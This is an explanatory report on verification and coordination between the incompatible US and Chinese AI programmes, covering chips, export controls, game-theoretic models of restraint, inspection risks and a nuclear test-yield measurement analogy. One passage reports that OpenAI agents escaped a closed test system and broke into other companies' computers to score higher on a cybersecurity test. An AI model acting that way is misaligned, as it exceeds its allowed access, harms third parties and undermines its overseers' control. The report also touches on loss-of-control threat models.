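# International verification and coordination institutions for two incompatible national AI programmes

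## What makes the two AI programmes incompatible?

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in artificial intelligence (AI). Each builds its most advanced systems on chips, software and suppliers that the other increasingly cannot use, may not buy or does not trust. Each programme consists of many companies, their data centres, the factories that supply them and the laws that govern them, rather than a single state project like the one that produced the atomic bomb.

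In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents. Researchers have proposed going much further, with agreed limits on what either side may build. A limit is of little use unless each side can check whether the other is keeping it, which arms control specialists call verification. Inspectors can verify a limit on missiles even when the two sides' missiles share no parts, because missiles can be counted from the outside. But much of what an AI inspector would want to examine is inside chips and software, so it matters whether the two sides use the same ones.

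### Compute, weights and the AI stack

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A company sets the weights by training. It feeds the model text, images or problems, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of chips. The result is a file of numbers. Running the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question, is called inference. Some companies keep the file secret, but others, such as the Chinese lab DeepSeek, publish it as an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run.

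Training and inference both use compute, or computing capacity. Analysts measure the size of a job in floating-point operations (FLOP) and the speed of a chip or data centre in operations per second (FLOP/s). Chips differ so much that analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak operations per second on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5. This measure leaves out memory, networking and software, which determine how much of the peak speed a company gets in practice.

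The layers between the silicon and the chatbot make up the AI stack.

| Layer | American-led stack | Chinese stack |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, XMC |
| AI chips | Nvidia; Google's TPUs | Huawei Ascend; Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba |
| Low-level software | CUDA (for Nvidia chips) | CANN (for Ascend chips) |
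| Programming framework | PyTorch, JAX | MindSpore; PyTorch through a plug-in |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Alibaba |

Nvidia designs its chips and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them, so even the American stack depends on foreign manufacturing. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, increasingly depends on SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. In a September 2026 report on whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch expects a gap of that size to last until 2030.

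Memory is the tighter constraint for now. A processor sits idle while it waits for data, so chip makers place stacks of very fast memory (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM) beside it. At the start of 2026, China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was producing too little HBM to supply hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Huawei responded by splitting its new chip, the Ascend 950, into two versions. One keeps HBM, while the other, the 950PR, probably uses slower, more plentiful memory and suits only part of the work of inference.

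Estimates of the resulting chip's performance differ. Epoch rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100 on 8-bit arithmetic, and puts Nvidia's newer B300 almost seven times ahead of the 950 on 4-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and its successor, the H200. Number formats probably explain much of the disagreement, since the Ascend handles 4-bit numbers natively and the older Nvidia chips do not. Huawei also narrows the gap by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. An estimate in Tom's Hardware puts CloudMatrix's power draw at nearly four times that of a comparable Nvidia system, though.

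Nvidia's lead in software predates its lead in AI. In 2007 it released CUDA, which lets programmers write ordinary code for graphics processors but works only with Nvidia's. Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend chips is CANN. Most AI developers write in Python with a framework, usually PyTorch, which passes the work to CUDA or CANN, so they notice the difference when something breaks. McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* quotes a developer who had spent months on an Ascend chip and described "a road full of pitfalls", with few other users online to ask for help.

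### Four kinds of incompatibility

The most literal incompatibility is technical, because code tuned for one programme's chips fails or runs badly on the other's. DeepSeek had this problem when it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch they still could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Industrial incompatibility means that the two programmes have no supplier in common. It is recent. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which also supply Nvidia. Huawei had stockpiled some foreign parts and smuggled others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that US rules stop Chinese firms from using factories abroad. Epoch expects the stock of foreign memory to run out during 2026. After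 that, apart from any smuggled parts, Huawei's chips will come from SMIC and Chinese memory makers.

Regulation also separates the programmes, because each government has its own tests and reporting duties and does not recognise the other's. For example, Washington began to license Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States had to verify each shipment's performance and security, and the Chinese buyer had to follow American compliance and screening procedures. Beijing decided separately whether the chip could enter China.

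China's decision to withhold import approval for Nvidia's H200 chips is the clearest example of political incompatibility, where a side refuses equipment that works and that it may lawfully buy. In November 2026 CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing did not want to rely more heavily on American technology. On the mainland, an eight-chip H200 server was on offer for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times the price of a year earlier. Beijing wants to avoid that reliance strongly enough to leave chips in storage while its own companies face such prices, and a dispute over alleged back doors in Nvidia's products has added to its distrust. American officials are no more trusting. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,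 Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use against computer networks.

The four kinds of incompatibility can change independently. Huawei may well fix its software within a few years, and the two governments could in principle recognise each other's tests, but neither step would give Beijing a reason to trust an American chip.

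### Where the stacks still overlap

The split is far from complete, and the two sides overlap most in software. Huawei maintains a plug-in, torch_npu, that lets ordinary PyTorch code run on Ascend chips, so developers can move off Nvidia's hardware and keep using a framework they know. The plug-in is outside PyTorch's main codebase, so a change to PyTorch can break it without any automatic test catching the fault. Huawei has nevertheless held a seat on the PyTorch Foundation's governing board since October 2023, and the existing members, including Nvidia, approved it unanimously. McMahon describes a second way to move between the two systems, an open file format for models called ONNX. A company can train a model on Nvidia chips, export it to ONNX and run it on Ascend, though some operations do not export cleanly.

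Models move between the two programmes' hardware more easily than code does, because weights are only numbers. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, notes that DeepSeek engineers its models to run on both Nvidia and Huawei processors. Anyone abroad can download them and run them on Nvidia hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that by October 2025 companies inside China were serving open-weight models on Huawei and Cambricon chips and had begun to train some models on domestic chips as well. It is unclear how far such training has progressed. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats whether that is technically plausible as an open question.

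Much of China's AI hardware is still foreign. Before export controls, Nvidia held about 90% of China's market for AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The research firm TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of the high-end market in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute.

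Chinese firms that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips could instead rent time on them in data centres outside China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips in these years and ranked far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

In late 2026, companies in the Chinese programme prefer Nvidia chips for training and are moving inference onto domestic chips, a split that Beijing encourages. Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they might buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training, and the government wants inference to go to Chinese processors first.

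### How large is the gap?

Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

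Where the memory comes from says more about the future than the total does:

| Ascend chips expected in 2026 | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. These estimates come from a model that relies on guesses about factory yields and stockpile sizes. Epoch argues that the gap is too wide for errors in those guesses to close. That seems right, since even if Huawei's output this year were three times the estimate, it would still be less than an eighth of Nvidia's.

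Comparing two companies leaves out other producers on both sides, including Huawei's domestic rivals. On the American side, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year. By Epoch's count of where chips have ended up since 2022, the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has about 10%, including the chips China makes itself.

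The difference can be seen in individual data centres. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on Ascend chips and has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the Horinger capacity from satellite images, company disclosures, what is known of the chips, and a model that infers power from cooling equipment.

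The gap between the models is harder to quantify, and the ratio between chip outputs is a poor guide to it. Bruegel calls DeepSeek's models highly competitive on performance for their price. Bessent says the United States has a technological lead but does not quantify it. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips "has been the primary constraint on China's AI progress". Her view is consistent with Chinese labs knowing how to build strong models but lacking the machines to train and serve as many of them as their American rivals can. Neither her view nor revenue shows how many months apart the models are, although China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

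### American chip policy up to November 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and has since widened the controls unevenly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that also covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

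In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The following month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The terms required testing and the screening of buyers, limited shipments to half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and put a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China. The US government approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

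Few chips followed, and Chinese customs officials at first blocked the imports. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that the BIS head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

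Bessent cited a "paucity of orders" as China builds its own stack. But Beijing kept orders low, so it is doubtful that they reflect what Chinese companies want. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no such licence, with a total list price of over $35 billion, and the chips in Hong Kong were waiting for a permit.

Washington next restricted remote access to rented chips. BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means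 more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s, less than a hundredth of the capacity at Horinger. Data centres that operate as one network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites.

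The rule contains a good deal more:

- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, unless the recipient is a qualifying American-owned company and the exporter reports the transaction.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or a social media user sees next, are exempt.
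- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is gone, including its export category for model weights.

In its press release, BIS (2026) presented the rule as closing a route around existing restrictions, but lawyers see a larger change. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity lay outside export controls because the seller ships nothing to the customer. BIS now maintains that supplying chips for this purpose has been unlawful since 2023. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, although Nvidia expects other buyers to make up the difference. China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures but gave no details, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

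If the rule works, it will push the two programmes further apart. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia uses someone else's data centre, whose operator American law can reach. It would have no such operator if it used Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia instead.

### What a split removes and what it leaves

For a verifier, a complete split would remove:

- a shared choke point, meaning a supplier on whom both programmes depend
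- a shared unit for measuring compute
- the ability to re-run the other side's work on one's own machines
- chips that both sides trust

It would leave:

- buildings
- electrical power
- heat
- network traffic
- people

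## Which problems need verification, and why do rivals resist it?

Some agreements between the two programmes need no inspector. Whether an agreement needs one depends on what happens to a party that complies when the other does not.

### Communication, exchange and verification

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had got out of a closed test system and used the internet to break into the computers of at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. If agents like these broke into systems in another country, a prompt warning would let engineers there disconnect the affected machines. The government that sends the warning may be embarrassed or reveal a weakness, but it does not fall behind if the other government later keeps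 quiet about an accident of its own. Warnings therefore need communication, which the incident channel is meant to provide.

To develop common test methods, the two sides need to share the ones they have. In Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Each side can try the other's methods on its own models and drop any methods that do not work, without having to trust the other's reported results. Some tests may be too sensitive to share, since a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon could itself contain useful instructions.

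A limit on training needs verification. Suppose both governments promise that no company will train a model above some compute threshold. If only one keeps the promise, its companies fall behind, and it may not discover the breach until the other side's stronger model appears. An agreement to slow AI development has the same problem. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, who has called for such a slowdown, told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not also slow down, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

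| Problem | What it requires | Result for a party that complies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an accident | Communication | Receives no warnings, as before |
| Common test methods | Exchange | Has given away some methods |
| Limit on the size of training runs | Verification | Falls behind |
| Slower pace of development | Verification | Falls behind |

The same subject can need more than one of these. Sharing a model's test results can be a simple exchange of information, but if Beijing offered them as a reason for Washington to lift a restriction, Washington would want to verify them.

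### A two-player game

Game theory shows how much verification a limit needs. Suppose each government chooses either to restrain its programme or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the government making the choice.

| Own choice | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

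A government's best choice depends on what it gains by racing alone. If that gain is the lower value, 3, and the other side restrains with probability *p*, then restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so restraint is better for a government that is more than 50% confident that the other will restrain too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because both sides prefer mutual restraint and each races only out of fear that the other will.

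Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental work, is a trust dilemma, in which even the winner would be worse off than if there had been no race. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any rival's armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that assumption and draw three consequences. A rival that saw such a system coming might attack the data centres before the system was finished. A system that powerful would also threaten its own developer if the developer lost control of it. And the few people who commanded it could overthrow their own government.

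They add that verification need not be perfect, because a government needs less confidence as mutual restraint becomes more valuable. In the game above, if mutual restraint were worth 6 instead of 4, a government would need to be only 25% confident.

If the payoff for racing alone is 5, the expected payoff for racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the other government shows restraint. This is 1 more than the expected payoff for restraint, whatever the value of *p*. Each government therefore races whatever it expects of the other, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not help, since a government that was certain of the other's restraint would still do better by racing.

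A penalty can change the result. Suppose that a government caught racing loses 4, and let *d* be the chance of detection. The average penalty for racing is then 4*d*, while its advantage over complying is 1. Complying is the better choice only when 4*d* is greater than 1, so the chance of detection must exceed 25%.

The version that applies depends on what each government believes about the dangers of winning. Katzke and Futerman's case is strongest for superintelligence that arrives suddenly and weaker for AI that gradually adds to economic and military strength. In the gradual case, a government may see much to gain and little danger in being ahead.

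Even a government that takes the dangers seriously may race. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build a system if America stops. If it regards a Chinese system as at least as disastrous as an uncontrolled American one, it will go ahead. Verification could reverse that decision by reducing the chance that China will build a system to below 10%.

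### What the game leaves out

The penalty of 4 deters cheating only if the other side can impose it before the violator gains a decisive result. Arms control specialists call the time from the start of a violation to that result breakout time. If half of all violators finished before the other side could respond, the average penalty for a detected violation would fall from 4 to 2, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 50% to deter cheating. If three-quarters finished before a response, even certain detection would only cancel the advantage of cheating.

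The other side must also be willing to respond to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to challenge an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after the opponent has stopped. If that is right, better detection alone would not deter much. A government that punished only half of the violations it found would need to find twice as many to punish the same number.

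False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because a government then expects punishment even when it complies. In the game, the chance of detecting a real violation would have to exceed the chance of a false accusation by 25 percentage points, so a check that flags innocent and guilty governments equally often adds no incentive to comply.

The game also gives both players the same payoffs, although the United States is ahead and an agreement to stop where they are would preserve its lead. If Beijing valued such a freeze at 2.5, it would still prefer the freeze to mutual racing, which gives it 2. But it would do better by racing whatever it expected Washington to do, even with the lower payoff of 3 for racing alone. A limit that is a trust dilemma for the leader can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for the follower.

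Neither player is really a single decision-maker. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that an AI treaty, like a nuclear one, would have to restrict companies as well as governments. A government might sign in good faith and fail to notice that one of its companies had broken the treaty.

### Why inspection can itself be a threat

In the game, raising the chance of detection has no downside. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the downside of better detection is the main reason states make so few arms control agreements. A state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory, so they find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete. They ask why states so seldom give that access.

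In the model, one state could arm and another monitors it. They bargain in each round, and the second state rewards the first for not arming. If the first state cheats, its effort succeeds with probability λ and the new weapons become known. If the effort has not yet succeeded, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. The state loses the reward in either case, so its chance of losing it in any round is λ + τ(1 − λ), or 37% if λ is 10% and τ is 30%. A deal holds if this chance, multiplied by the value of the reward, exceeds what the state expects to gain by arming.

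Inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base and what else is in it. Past some level of access, the inspecting state does better by using that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. Without this military risk, the two sides could always find a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, by raising transparency (τ) to a level below 100% at which cheating was no longer worthwhile. Because the risk exists, an agreement needs both enough transparency to deter cheating and enough security for the inspected state. No agreement is possible when the least access that would satisfy one side is more than the other can safely give.

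Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. That office was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

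Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and nobody had to admit inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspections would have shown which they were making. Britain refused such inspections, partly to hide how dangerously low its military stocks were.

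Some scholars give more weight to domestic politics, especially hawks who reject any inspection scheme as too weak. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can block agreements because inspections strict enough to satisfy them are usually too dangerous for the other side to accept. Their cases support this well, although the Iraqi case depends on inferring Saddam's motives from captured recordings and from which sites his officials closed.

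### Weights, algorithms and military data centres

Two of Coe and Vaynman's conditions are relevant to AI, although they do not discuss it. Inspections must be more intrusive when the banned activity resembles a permitted one, and they are more dangerous when a state keeps other secrets in the same place. AI meets both conditions, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve a permitted one, and the same building can hold weights, training methods and military work.

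Letting a rival inspect model weights carries a risk that letting it inspect a missile does not, because an inspector who copies the weights has the model itself. That risk matters most to companies that keep their weights secret, such as OpenAI, and much less to developers that publish theirs, such as DeepSeek. The two sides would therefore not give up the same thing by opening their weights to inspection.

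Inspections could expose the algorithms of both American and Chinese companies. To check how much compute a training run used, an inspector might ask to see its code and data, or to rerun part of it. The code would also show how the company got good results from its chips. American methods would help Chinese labs make better use of their scarce chips, while Chinese methods, developed under that scarcity, could be even more productive on America's much larger supply of chips.

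Military data centres most closely resemble the bases in Coe and Vaynman's examples. A visit would reveal their layout, power supply and cooling, which an attacker could use to choose targets. Records of what the chips were doing might show which weapons or intelligence systems relied on them. A government could keep inspectors out of all military sites, but it could then hide a forbidden training run in one.

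China would have a further reason to refuse inspection. If Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips make up about a third of the country's compute, inspectors would find many of them, and Washington could use the serial numbers and shipping records to close the smuggling routes. Inspectors might also discover that Chinese chips performed worse than their makers claimed, which Beijing could want to hide for much the same reason that Britain hid its empty stores.

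Checks can be designed to reveal less, however, as the negotiations over the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles show. Washington first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides settled on a narrower scheme, which included a sensor outside a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they accepted the scheme because it would catch enough of them at a risk both could tolerate.

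A comparable device for AI would be an information barrier, which measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. Katzke and Futerman suggest another measure, keeping the largest training clusters away from the chips that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one without seeing the other. They concede that a treaty covering AI in general would probably fail, because AI's civilian and military uses are too hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence projects, which would need the largest data centres unless developers learn to spread training over many sites or do it with far less compute.

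States could also hand inspections to a third party that reports only whether each side is complying. Coe and Vaynman regard this as a complete solution in principle. But both sides would have to believe that no intelligence service could penetrate the inspectorate, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that.

These methods reduce the trade-off but do not remove it. The missile sensor had to check one thing about a large object of known dimensions. Determining whether a chip is training a forbidden model is harder, and the equipment would need much closer access to secret information.

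### Why Beijing suspects a trap

Amodei's September 2026 essay, which called on the industry to slow down, was easy for Chinese critics to attack. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk backed the proposal. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that the essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Two months later, the US government restricted remote access.

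According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, the state-owned China Daily compared the three executives' plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times, another state newspaper, argued that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both aimed to contain China. An industry analyst told the paper that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

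China's minister of state security complained more broadly, in a magazine published under the country's internet regulator, that some countries invoke national security to keep advanced technology from others. *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian-language article in The Insider, reports this complaint and notes that Amodei's essay also urged Washington to seek international limits together with Beijing. That part of the essay fits the charge of containment less well.

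Chinese state media write to influence readers, so their articles do not prove what Chinese leaders think in private. The suspicion is still reasonable, because a freeze would leave China with about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and the best-known proposal for a slowdown came with a request to reduce that share.

Chinese officials acknowledge the danger. Premier Li Qiang warned in June of serious consequences if governance failed to keep up with the technology, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Two days after Amodei's essay, a Chinese standards body published a framework that warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount". According to The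 Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, he nevertheless accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such restrictions are narrower than a limit on all large training runs but would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to examine what a model can do as well as how much compute went into it.

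### Why Washington wants to keep its lead

President Trump's simpler objection is that the United States has a lead to protect. After the September summit he said the country was at least a year ahead of China and would not be "putting on brakes." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." His objection applies to both problems with a limit, since restraint would give up some of the lead and inspection might reveal the knowledge behind it.

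The American lead may be smaller than Trump thinks. Global Times cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A small difference in test scores can take many months to close, so this figure does not directly contradict Trump's. Trump's belief matters more than the actual lead for predicting American policy.

He went further at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) reports that he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, but added that its bad elements needed careful management. Congress shows little sign of a different approach. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium.

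### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Many people who build these systems want governments to have the option of slowing AI development. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building the tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

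The signatories' reasoning in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* closely follows the two-player game. They say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, and were particularly concerned about automated AI research.

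The request is easier to accept than a treaty because it does not call for a slowdown. A government that intends to keep racing can still pay for verification research if it wants the option of slowing down later. The international part of the request may be the hardest to carry out, because Beijing already suspects back doors in Nvidia's chips and would have similar doubts about monitoring equipment designed only by Americans.

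## How can programmes on different chips be measured on one scale?

An inspector with full access to a data centre would still have to turn instrument readings into a number that both governments accept. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with underground nuclear tests. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited each test to 150 kilotons, but the two sides had not agreed on how to measure a test's yield. The same explosion produces a stronger seismic signal in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, and for much of the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of violations that were probably errors in converting signal strength to yield.

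### One explosion, two magnitudes

The limit was a last-minute political choice. Negotiators drafted the treaty in about three weeks and printed it with a blank for the threshold, according to a Soviet-side recollection, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007). The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine write in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits, and that 150 was probably chosen because it interfered least with the American weapons programme.

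Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude, which is a logarithm of how much the ground moves. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a relation for each country's main test site, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk (Kazakhstan): m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

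The relations differ because the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs seismic waves, while the rock under Semipalatinsk absorbs much less. A 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 log 150, or 6.082. An American analyst using the Nevada relation would solve 3.92 + 0.81 log Y = 6.082 and get about 470 kilotons, three times the legal limit. Conversely, a 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of 5.683, which a Soviet analyst using the Semipalatinsk relation would read as 44 kilotons. Without a correction, American analysts would therefore mistake any Soviet test between 44 and 150 kilotons for a violation.

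American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. To work out the correction for Semipalatinsk, the scientists needed a set of Soviet explosions of known size, which Moscow had not published. Evernden and Marsh (1987) point out that Washington had published enough American yields to fix the Nevada relation accurately.

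The treaty would have filled the gap. Its protocol required each side to hand over the yields of two past tests for every geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he preferred to seek a complete ban on tests, and some senators later objected that the United States could not measure Soviet explosions well enough. Their objection delayed ratification, and with it the exchange of data that could have settled the dispute. The exchange took place in June 1988, more than twelve years after both sides began observing the limit.

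Meanwhile, the US Air Force's monitoring network reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. In 1977 its scientific panel accepted that the readings needed a correction, but chose one about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to make sure it did not underestimate a Soviet test. The government's formula was secret, but under the published relations above, half the correction would still make a legal 150-kiloton test read as about 265. From 1981 until 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes put the seven largest Soviet tests of 1976 to 1982 close to 150 kilotons, while those who alleged cheating put them at 260 to 800.

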